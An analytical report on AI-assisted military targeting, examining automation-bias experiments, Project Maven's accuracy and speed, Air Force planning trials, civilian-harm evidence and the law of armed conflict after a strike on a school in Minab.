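The right-hand end of the curve is also less certain than the middle because few people had a strong AI background. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from zero to one. The model accounts for very little of the variation in who changed their answers, so an officer's AI background would be a poor guide to the officer's behavior.

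Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Participants followed a human slightly more often than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but they preferred the AI when testing was described as still under way.

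### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

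Participants first learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had ten or seven seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft and choose "friendly" or "enemy". The first five test rounds were easier, and the visible features were enough to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, a whole feature could be hidden.

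Participants then received a message with advice, for example that an AI algorithm which had "undergone extensive testing and training" had identified the aircraft as an enemy. In other messages, the adviser was an algorithm that was still being tested, or a human analyst with either level of preparation. Participants were reminded of their first answer and asked for a final one. In about one round in nine, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

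The researchers used the easier rounds with AI advice for the main comparison. They counted an error of commission when a participant changed a right answer to match the AI's wrong one.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
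| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row look low because they include rounds in which the advice was correct, so nobody could make this error. The advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the rate in those rounds is roughly double, about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which covers only the rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 errors, and its margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

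Even the doubled rates understate the effect of bad advice, because in some of those rounds the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. Among people who started with the right answer, the share who abandoned it must have been higher.

The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept that answer apparently counts as having rejected the advice.

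The arithmetic supports this reading. Four of the nine types of message came from an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The total therefore seems to include every such round, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. If the advice was correct in about 258 of them, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. But the cadets had been right in 77 percent of rounds. If they did about as well here, they had agreed with the AI from the start in about 200 of the 229 cases and refused correct advice in only about 30.

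That estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. Still, the published figures are not good evidence that aversion was common, or that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it.

### Were the cadets better judges of AI?

The difference in errors of commission is probably real, but it may not reflect a better understanding of AI. Civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice from an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

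Cadets also rarely changed their answers, whether the advice came from an AI (6.5 percent of rounds) or a human (6.1 percent). The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of change for both groups without explaining the difference, but cadets changed their answers less often than the other group by either measure. Much of their advantage may have come from trusting their own eyes, a habit that is less useful when they have only an old file and cannot see the aircraft.

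The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the message said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it said testing was unfinished. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is fair if such claims are usually true. In the experiment, the advice was right about half the time under either description, so the claim was no guide to its accuracy. Officers who respond to such claims in this way depend on the testing having been done, and on the claim describing the version they are using.

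In the accompanying survey, cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by seven points.

Several differences between the groups make it hard to credit military education for any of this. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to a wide public. The cadets were American, mostly men, and took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, so attendance was not random.

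Cadets are also not targeting staff. They had not worked twelve-hour shifts with the system, no commander was waiting for a list, and their mistakes in identifying aircraft would harm nobody. Each decision took seconds, and they could check the picture themselves. An analyst checking whether a building is still a barracks may need an hour and a source outside the program.

Most importantly for Minab, the experiment could not measure errors of omission. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answer, so the researchers could not see whether the absence of a warning made them careless. Kahn and colleagues describe a related danger, in which users believe a system has abilities its designers never gave it, as some Central Command staff reportedly did with Maven.

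### What serving officers say and do

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed people with far more experience. They were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each read descriptions of an imaginary war in which the Army used a new AI technology. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilians killed. The officers then rated their trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

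Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. The heaviest civilian losses had the largest effect, lowering average trust to 0.47. Officers also trusted AI more when it was regulated, whether domestically or internationally, but China or Russia adopting the same technology made no difference to their trust.

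Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. They do show that senior officers want to know how accurate a system is and whom it harms. But he asked officers about their trust and did not test whether they could spot a mistake. The scenarios also stated how precise each system was and how many civilians had died, neither of which an officer knows for certain before approving a strike. High precision was among the factors that most increased their trust, and the older studies suggest that people stop catching errors when a system is nearly always right.

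In the largest recent study, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions about strikes using a replica of a targeting decision-support system. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), online in July. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

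Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. More detailed information closed the gap. He writes that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption of automation bias so often without evidence that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also calls his own work "a single study with clear limitations".

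This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It does not show that they scrutinise targets enough, because the experiment compared a machine with a human source, and people can trust both too much. The reviewers of the Belgrade target believed a position that a person had worked out. If officers approved 80 percent of an analyst's bad targets and 70 percent of a machine's, a comparison would show aversion to the machine, but most of the bad targets would still be approved.

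Reluctance to approve a target is also harmful aversion only if the machine's advice was right. An officer who hesitates over a recommendation to hit a building full of people may be showing good judgement. Participants in a study also know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful than they would be when reviewing their hundredth target during a night of real operations. The experiment can't settle the dispute over accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza, because it didn't reproduce those conditions.

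None of these experiments tested a language model, although the Pentagon has several in Maven. Participants in the aircraft studies got a one-word identification and a sentence about testing, whereas a language model can write a fluent page of reasons. Kahn and colleagues note that today's AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. *Black Box Warning* predicts that doctors who use language models will make errors of commission for much the same reason. That is a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction for targeting too.

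### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. The West Point comparison is consistent with a benefit, but the researchers did not compare trained with untrained cadets. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that the amount of training may matter. A one-hour introduction that mainly demonstrates what a tool can do might make a sceptical officer overconfident. Training that requires officers to find the tool's mistakes would probably work better, though neither study tested it.

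*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl, Fleiß and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for warning people about errors in advance. Participants chose job applicants with the help of AI. The researchers warned one group that the system could make errors, told a second group that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a control group neither message. In the first task, the warned group spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, against 48 seconds in the control group, and clicked on them almost twice as often. But the warned group spent less time on the less detailed pages. Each group had only about 30 people, and their behaviour varied widely.

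The reminder of responsibility had much less effect. The group that received it spent 55 seconds on the same pages, close to the control group's time. However, Goddard and colleagues list accountability among the factors that reduce automation bias, in an abstract reproduced by Ethics and Psychology (2026). The evidence is therefore mixed, and gives limited support to the Pentagon's argument that human judgement is secure because commanders answer for every strike. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the opposite worry, that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a machine when things go wrong.

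Telling people how far to trust the software clearly changes their behaviour, as the cadets' response to the testing label showed, but the statement has to be true and specific to reduce errors. An officer learns nothing about the file on the screen from "extensively tested", whereas she would know what to do next if she read "building last checked in 2019". Goddard and colleagues' list includes updated confidence levels and software that provides information instead of a recommendation. A date on a record does both, provided it is the date someone last looked at the building and not the date someone last edited the file.

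It is harder to judge whether explanations help. The Israeli study found that explanatory features reduced aversion and made people consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In the clinic example, the software might explain its recommendation by citing the dish in an old photograph, the site's military label and its position above the port. All three details would accurately reflect an outdated record, and they might persuade an officer who had been right to hesitate.

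Researchers disagree about whether forced independent checks work. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs push people to question the software's output and verify it themselves. According to the prescribing study, the interventions tested by 2017, including those aimed at verification, had little success. If a rule tells people to check, they can easily satisfy it by glancing at the screen and ticking a box.

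The aircraft experiments had a stronger check, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. This may be one reason so few cadets gave up a right answer, but it is impossible to know from these studies because nobody saw the advice first. Targeting staff usually see a building's recorded label, such as "barracks", before they look at the picture. A system could instead show an analyst recent images without the label and ask what the building is. This check would be independent only if the images and the label came from different sources.

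Nobody has yet tested these remedies against the error that matters most for stale intelligence. Researchers could give targeting staff a set of files, some with outdated descriptions and none with a warning. They would tell only half the staff that the software does not check dates, then count how many people in each group opened the recent photograph. The cadets at West Point finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, so a military about to buy such software could run this kind of test without much delay.

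## Does faster targeting cause more mistakes?

The experiments on trust gave each participant a handful of cases, but targeting staff at the start of a war may have thousands to get through in a day. Whether working faster causes more mistakes depends on which part of the work the software speeds up and how staff use the time they save. Klare writes that many analysts think the risk of error naturally rises as people get less time to review what the software proposes, but that isn't true in every case.

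### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula makes the claim easier to examine:

Expected wrong strikes = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of targets, p is the share of them that are wrong (for example, because a barracks has become a school), and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch before the strike. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real campaign.

Suppose 1 percent of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 percent of those ten errors, one wrong strike goes ahead, and if they catch half, five go ahead.

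Speed can do harm only by changing one of the terms in the formula. If shifts keep fifty reviewers on duty for 24 hours, they can spend 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but only about seven minutes on each of 10,000. An analyst can find a recent image, compare it with the file and search for the address in 72 minutes, but can perhaps only read the file in seven. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 50 percent as a result, wrong strikes rise from one to fifty, because the list is ten times as long and reviewers miss five times as large a share of the errors.

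If the commander instead brings in ten times as many equally good reviewers, the catch rate stays at 90 percent and ten wrong strikes go ahead, ten times as many as with the original list but at the same error rate. If staff handle the original 1,000 targets faster without cutting the review, neither the number of errors nor the error rate rises. So speed raises the error rate when it lowers d, or when it raises N without a matching increase in review. A longer list may also raise p, since planners are likely to start with the sites they know best.

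Reviewers can spend more time on riskier entries. The fifty reviewers could spend an hour on each of the 1,000 riskiest entries out of 10,000 and still have 80 seconds for each of the others. But someone first has to identify the risky entries, such as an old record for a site next to houses.

Outsiders can't determine p or d for the US target list. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. He said that internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went far longer without review. His account doesn't show how many of the records were wrong.

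If the Minab school was the only wrong building among the first day's targets in Iran, the error rate was close to Hamre's provisional figure for the 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. Nobody outside the US military can confirm that it was the only one, and some errors may never come to light.

### Moving data and judging it

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. He is quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. His figures are a rough recollection by the programme's founder, but they fit the explainer's account of analysts collecting printouts from terminals in different places.

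Suppose each target takes 100 minutes, 97 to gather data and three to judge the target, and software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. The commander can keep the list the same length and allow up to 93 minutes to judge each target, or make the list ten times as long and still allow only three. With the longer list, the software's maker could truthfully claim that nobody had cut the time for judging each target, but ten times as many wrong entries would get through.

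CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but the explainer measures neither, and the gains it lists are in speed, volume and staffing. It cites an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson also says that language models raised the number of targets the system could process daily from about 1,000 to 5,000. For the fifty hypothetical reviewers, that would cut the time per target from 72 minutes to about 14. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding, though this is a reporter's informed judgement rather than a measurement.

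Woodcock and Dorsey go further and argue that friction in the process "is not inefficiency", because it gives people room to verify, doubt and assess the law. Some friction does help in this way. For example, an analyst who has to phone another office for a photograph may learn that the site has changed. But an analyst learns nothing about a building by copying its coordinates from one screen to another, and may mistype a digit each time. Software that does the copying saves time and may also lower p.

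### Twenty people with Maven

The best-known measurement of Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the software with its makers in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

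Probasco doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets on a range, where the Army would already know about any change in a site's use, such as a new school. The result is good evidence that software can replace a lot of labour, but it doesn't show how many wrong entries twenty people would catch. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference Probasco reports is in staff.

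Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Woodcock and Dorsey describe this as a goal of generating up to 1,000 targets an hour, but the figure includes decisions to dismiss a target. If twenty people divided the decisions among themselves and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That may be enough to reject a burnt-out tank in a clear picture, but it isn't enough to find out who now uses a building.

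Users also caught some of the software's errors during the exercises. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and the developers worked with them to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy drop. They could see this by comparing the software's labels with the picture on the screen. They would get no such sign that a database entry was outdated, because the entry would look the same after a school opened at the site.

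### How accurate is the image recognition?

Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, and Tech Brew also attributes them to US military testing as of that year.

The published accounts don't separate missed objects from false alarms, although the two endanger different people. A missile launcher that the software misses can still fire at US forces, while labelling a farm lorry as a launcher endangers its driver.

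Suppose the 60 percent means that 400 of every 1,000 labels are wrong. An analyst who spotted 84 percent of those would leave 64 wrong labels. In bad weather, with 700 wrong labels, 112 would remain. A real analyst would probably do worse, because people are also likely to misread the blurred pictures that the software mislabels.

Accuracy also depends on where the military uses a model. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

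A model's confidence scores can also be wrong. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Staff who are short of time might use such a score to decide which targets to examine closely, and this tool's score would have made them less likely to check its mistakes.

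The accuracy figures are more than two years old, and image recognition has probably improved since. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no newer error rates. None of these figures is directly relevant to the Minab error, which was in the database.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in which software and people planned the same missions. It calls them DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The task was to produce "courses of action", such as which aircraft should strike a given target with which weapons.

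| Experiment | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Software about seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | Software: 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people: 3 in about 16 minutes | Some of the software's plans would not work |
| DASH-3 | Software: under a minute; people: about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

Major General Robert Claude said the faults in the second experiment were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he pointed out that the developers had only two weeks to build their tools, which was too little time for all the necessary checks. The Air Force's own account, by Henley (2025), was more favourable, reporting that machines took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more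 options than teams without them. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* adds that the machines' accuracy was comparable to people's and could in some cases exceed 90 percent after minor changes. These accounts are compatible if many of the human plans had faults too.

Two companies' tools produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 90 percent of those were sound, an officer would still face about 30 faulty plans for each problem. She needs only one good plan, but she can't read 300 in the time the software saved her, so she has to rely on the software's ranking or pick from the top few.

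The third experiment is the best evidence that software can be both faster and more accurate. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the official results and adds that the organisers saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Seven development teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which some people forgot or misremembered. The developers of the best tool had converted all the text and spreadsheets into a form it could use. The 97 percent figure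 applies only to that tool, so it doesn't show how a typical tool performed. Ohlund said that none of the industry tools was ready for operations, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

Simulated weather played only a small part in the third experiment, because staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand. The experiment left out much of a known problem, since weather caused both the error that Claude described and the drop in Maven's image recognition.

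None of the three experiments tested whether the target was correctly labeled. In the example of the radar station that has become a clinic, a "viable and tactically valid" plan would destroy the clinic. Better planning could protect civilians in other ways, but the factors Ohlund lists, such as fuel, timing, risk and routes, don't explicitly include the people living nearby.

### Did Maven reduce civilian harm in practice?

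Supporters argue that AI reduces collateral damage by distinguishing targets better, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, tries to check this claim against real strikes in Somalia. US forces introduced Maven's algorithms there in December 2017, and the investigation finds no evidence that they reduced harm.

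Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, reports that Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived, with at least 25 civilian deaths, and 153 strikes in the two years after, with at least 79. If deaths had risen only in line with strikes, there would have been about 60, so deaths per strike rose by about a third.

This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. In the same period, the US government loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on contractors. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified. The totals also include any civilians who died in attacks on correctly identified fighters, so they don't measure how often strikes hit the wrong target. But the increase does make it harder to claim with confidence that the software made strikes safer.

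Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven played a known part. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. Without the detection, the commander might not have called in the attack.

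### Software as a check on old records

There is a strong argument that AI could prevent more mistakes than it causes, because people can't look at everything. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Experienced staff are also scarce. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field and says he could barely find people for the jobs as early as 2017. Without software, many fixed sites may not be checked at all.

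For each record, a program could fetch the newest satellite image and compare it with the one staff used at the last review. It could mark new walls, entrances or playgrounds, then search online maps, business listings and school websites for the address in the local language. If anything contradicted the label, the program would hold the record and show the evidence to an analyst. The Decoder mentions an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps. The program could also search intelligence databases that aren't linked to the target database. The 2019 note about Minab was missed because that link didn't exist.

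Such a check would raise d. If the military ran it every month in peacetime, it would also lower p, because analysts could correct a record years before anyone needed it. This approach suits fixed sites well, and a fast program could check files that a careful person would never get to.

Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. He compares the debate to the one about self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though a single crash can turn the public against them. Anyone can check such a claim about cars against accidents per mile, but armed forces publish no comparable rate for strikes. Albergotti also concedes that, in the worst case, automation could make deadly errors at scale.

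After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that checks target data for inconsistencies, according to an anonymous account. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection in the company's sales message. The function is a sensible response to the error, but the anonymous account does not show that it works.

### What would show that such a check works?

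The check has to catch most of the wrong records without producing more false alarms than the staff can investigate. Suppose it examines 10,000 records, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 90 of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones, or 495. The fifty reviewers then have 585 flags to investigate. At half an hour each, that takes about 290 hours, and the reviewers have 1,200 hours in a day. They could examine every flag properly, although only about one in seven would turn out to be a wrong record.

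If the false-alarm rate were 30 percent, the analysts would have 3,060 flags to check, which would take 1,530 hours, more than they have. They would have to skip some, and with about thirty false alarms for every real error, they might start dismissing flags at a glance. A claim that the software "catches 90 percent of errors" therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

The ten wrong records that the software misses are harder to count, because nothing draws attention to them. A tester would need a set of sites whose current use people on the ground have confirmed. Some would be former military buildings that now house schools or clinics, and others would be unchanged. Someone other than the vendor should choose the sites and keep the answers secret. Minab would be a poor test, since developers now know what the software should find there.

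The test should include towns where schools have no website and places with poor or cloudy images, because the check might work well in a city with detailed online maps but fail in a village. An enemy could also get around the check by listing a barracks as a school, so commanders need a way to investigate flagged targets instead of just removing them from the target list.

The Pentagon would then have to test the staff and the software together. Suppose analysts alone catch half of the wrong entries and the software flags 90 percent. If the analysts still checked every record themselves, and their misses were unrelated to the software's, the two together would catch 95 percent. If they stopped checking unflagged records, as the experiments on over-trust suggest some would, the share caught would be 90 percent at best. The share would be lower still if commanders overrode the flags, as they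 reportedly overrode alerts about old records before the war with Iran.

Suppose 1 percent of the targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong. If software raised the share of these errors caught before a strike from 50 to 90 percent, the number of wrong strikes would fall from five to one. But if the commander took the better check as a reason to approve a list of 10,000 targets with the same error rate, ten wrong strikes would go ahead, twice as many as before the military bought the software.

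## What must the person who approves a strike do under present rules?

International law requires everyone who plans or approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, whether an analyst or software suggested it. The law sets no maximum error rate for a target list. US rules let commanders decide how to verify a target, and the formal vetting procedure is optional. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school in Minab was a war crime, because US forces had been reckless about what they were hitting. The US government rejected the finding, and some international lawyers doubt the mission's reasoning.

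### What the law of armed conflict requires

Most of the written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike from March, explains that the main provisions on targets and precautions still bind the United States as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also includes precautions in attack.

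Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". For the radar station that has become a clinic, whether the building is a military objective depends on its use on the day of the strike. The database label is only evidence of that use, and a recommendation from software that relies on the same label adds no further evidence.

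When in doubt, attackers must presume that a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is civilian. This presumption helps less when intelligence is stale. Just Security argues that a primary school in session is not an ambiguous case, which is true of the building itself. But an officer who sees only the word "barracks" has no doubt, so the presumption cannot protect the school until someone looks at the building.

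A proportionality assessment, which compares expected civilian harm with military gain, is also unreliable if the record is wrong. If the software estimates that a strike on the old radar station would kill nobody, but the building is now a clinic with thirty patients inside, the estimate is worthless. The question of proportionality should not have arisen at all, because a clinic that only treats patients is not a lawful target.

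Both principles therefore depend on the duty of precaution in Article 57 of the protocol. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and take constant care to spare civilians. The wording covers the staff who prepare the file as well as the commander who signs it.

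Article 57 does not prescribe a method for verifying a target that software has suggested. In practice, a commander would need to know what the suggestion is based on, when someone last looked at the site, and whether any second source is independent of the first. If nobody can answer these questions, the commander can order a check, postpone the strike or take the target off the list.

The duty to call off an attack may also matter at Minab. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound, and after the first the principal moved children to a prayer room, which the second struck. If officers could have seen the effect of the first missile in time, they should have stopped the others. But the father waiting outside heard the later blasts within about ten seconds. If he was right, nobody had time to reassess, and planners had to take care earlier, when they assigned several missiles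 to the site.

### How much checking is feasible?

A landmine treaty ratified by the United States defines feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. Just Security likewise explains that feasibility depends on the time and resources available. Staff with four minutes to stop a missile launcher may have to rely on one drone picture, but staff planning to strike a fixed building can usually get a new satellite image and search for the address. Just Security says the use of data years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible", since unclassified satellite images showed that the building had become a school.

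Better software should make the duty more demanding. If a program can compare two satellite images in a minute, a commander who has it can hardly argue that the comparison would have taken too long. A military that buys AI to speed up targeting can therefore also check more, and a court could reasonably expect it to do so.

Staff cuts have the opposite effect. They left Central Command without a full civilian-harm team to review its targets. If feasibility depended only on the staff available at the time, a government could reduce its legal duty by dismissing the people who check targets. The UN mission seems to have rejected that idea. According to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*, it took into account the "deprioritisation" of civilian harm mitigation by senior US leaders.

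Article 57 does not address attackers who set their own deadline. The better reading is that they cannot use that deadline as an excuse, at least for fixed targets, because the duty of care applies throughout planning, including the choice of date. A government that gives its staff three days to review 1,000 targets has itself limited how much checking is feasible.

One could reasonably reply that surprise matters militarily, and that the people who set the timetable did not review the files.

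These replies are a better defense for the staff than for the government. An analyst may truthfully say that there was no time to check more buildings, but commanders could have left the unchecked ones out of the first wave and struck them later in the week.

### Required and optional steps in US targeting

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doing everything feasible to verify the target | Required | Customary law |
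| Confirming a lawful target with current data from all sources | Required by doctrine | Joint targeting manual, as Just Security describes it |
| Formal target vetting | Optional; the commander may start it | Non-public targeting manual, as Bloomberg reported |
| Legal review | Built into the cycle at each level of command | US doctrine, as Just Security describes it |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Routine in recent years, never mandatory | Officials in the Minab inquiry |
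| Reporting and investigating a possible violation | Required | Joint Chiefs' instruction and Law of War Manual, as Just Security describes them |

A commander who skips vetting must still verify the target in some other way, so the two rules in the table are compatible. But a rule that allows any method is hard to enforce. If vetting were compulsory, an inspector could check for a signature and a date. Under the present rule, to show that a commander did less than was feasible, the inspector has to reconstruct what staff knew, which images they could have obtained and how many hours they had.

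The legal review does not fill this gap, because the lawyer works from the same record. The lawyer can ask how old the information is, but someone else has to find the new picture.

### Why Directive 3000.09 barely covers decision support

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy and the use of force is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed definition of "appropriate". A person does not have to approve every shot, since a ship's defences may fire at incoming missiles by themselves under supervision.

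The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and help set priorities, as long as a person makes the selection. Maven performs similar functions, but it runs in a headquarters and doesn't fire weapons. On the ordinary reading it is not a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply to it. Britain's rules on dependable AI expressly cover decision-support software.

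Software that passes coordinates to a missile is arguably part of a weapon system. If so, the directive would require realistic testing of it, and a test with real staff might have shown that some of them wrongly expected Maven to flag old data. But the strike on the school would still not have breached the rule on human judgement, because a person approved the target and, as far as anyone knows, the missiles flew where officers had sent them. Officials could destroy a school while complying fully with the directive, which does not require the person who selects a target to have current information about it.

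President Trump's June order called for an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. An update limited to weapons would leave the same gap.

### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022. The mission consists of three independent experts and is chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. Its report of 17 September 2026 also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protesters, so it is hard to argue that the mission favors Tehran.

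To establish who fired the missiles, the mission relied partly on the fact that only the United States has Tomahawks in this war and partly on press reports about the preliminary US inquiry, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It then found that the school was clearly identifiable and that no information pointed to military use. Survivors said that missiles struck the school twice. The mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the naval complex next door.

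The most contested step concerns what the attackers knew. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its conclusion that the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. On that basis, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

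The mission wrote that US forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and that they did not verify it adequately. Officials had earlier told US reporters that the error came from an old label in the database. Both accounts could be true if the label put the building on the target list and the tip made the strike urgent. Such a tip would give the attackers a better excuse for haste, because a person can leave, but also a reason to look closely at who else was in the building.

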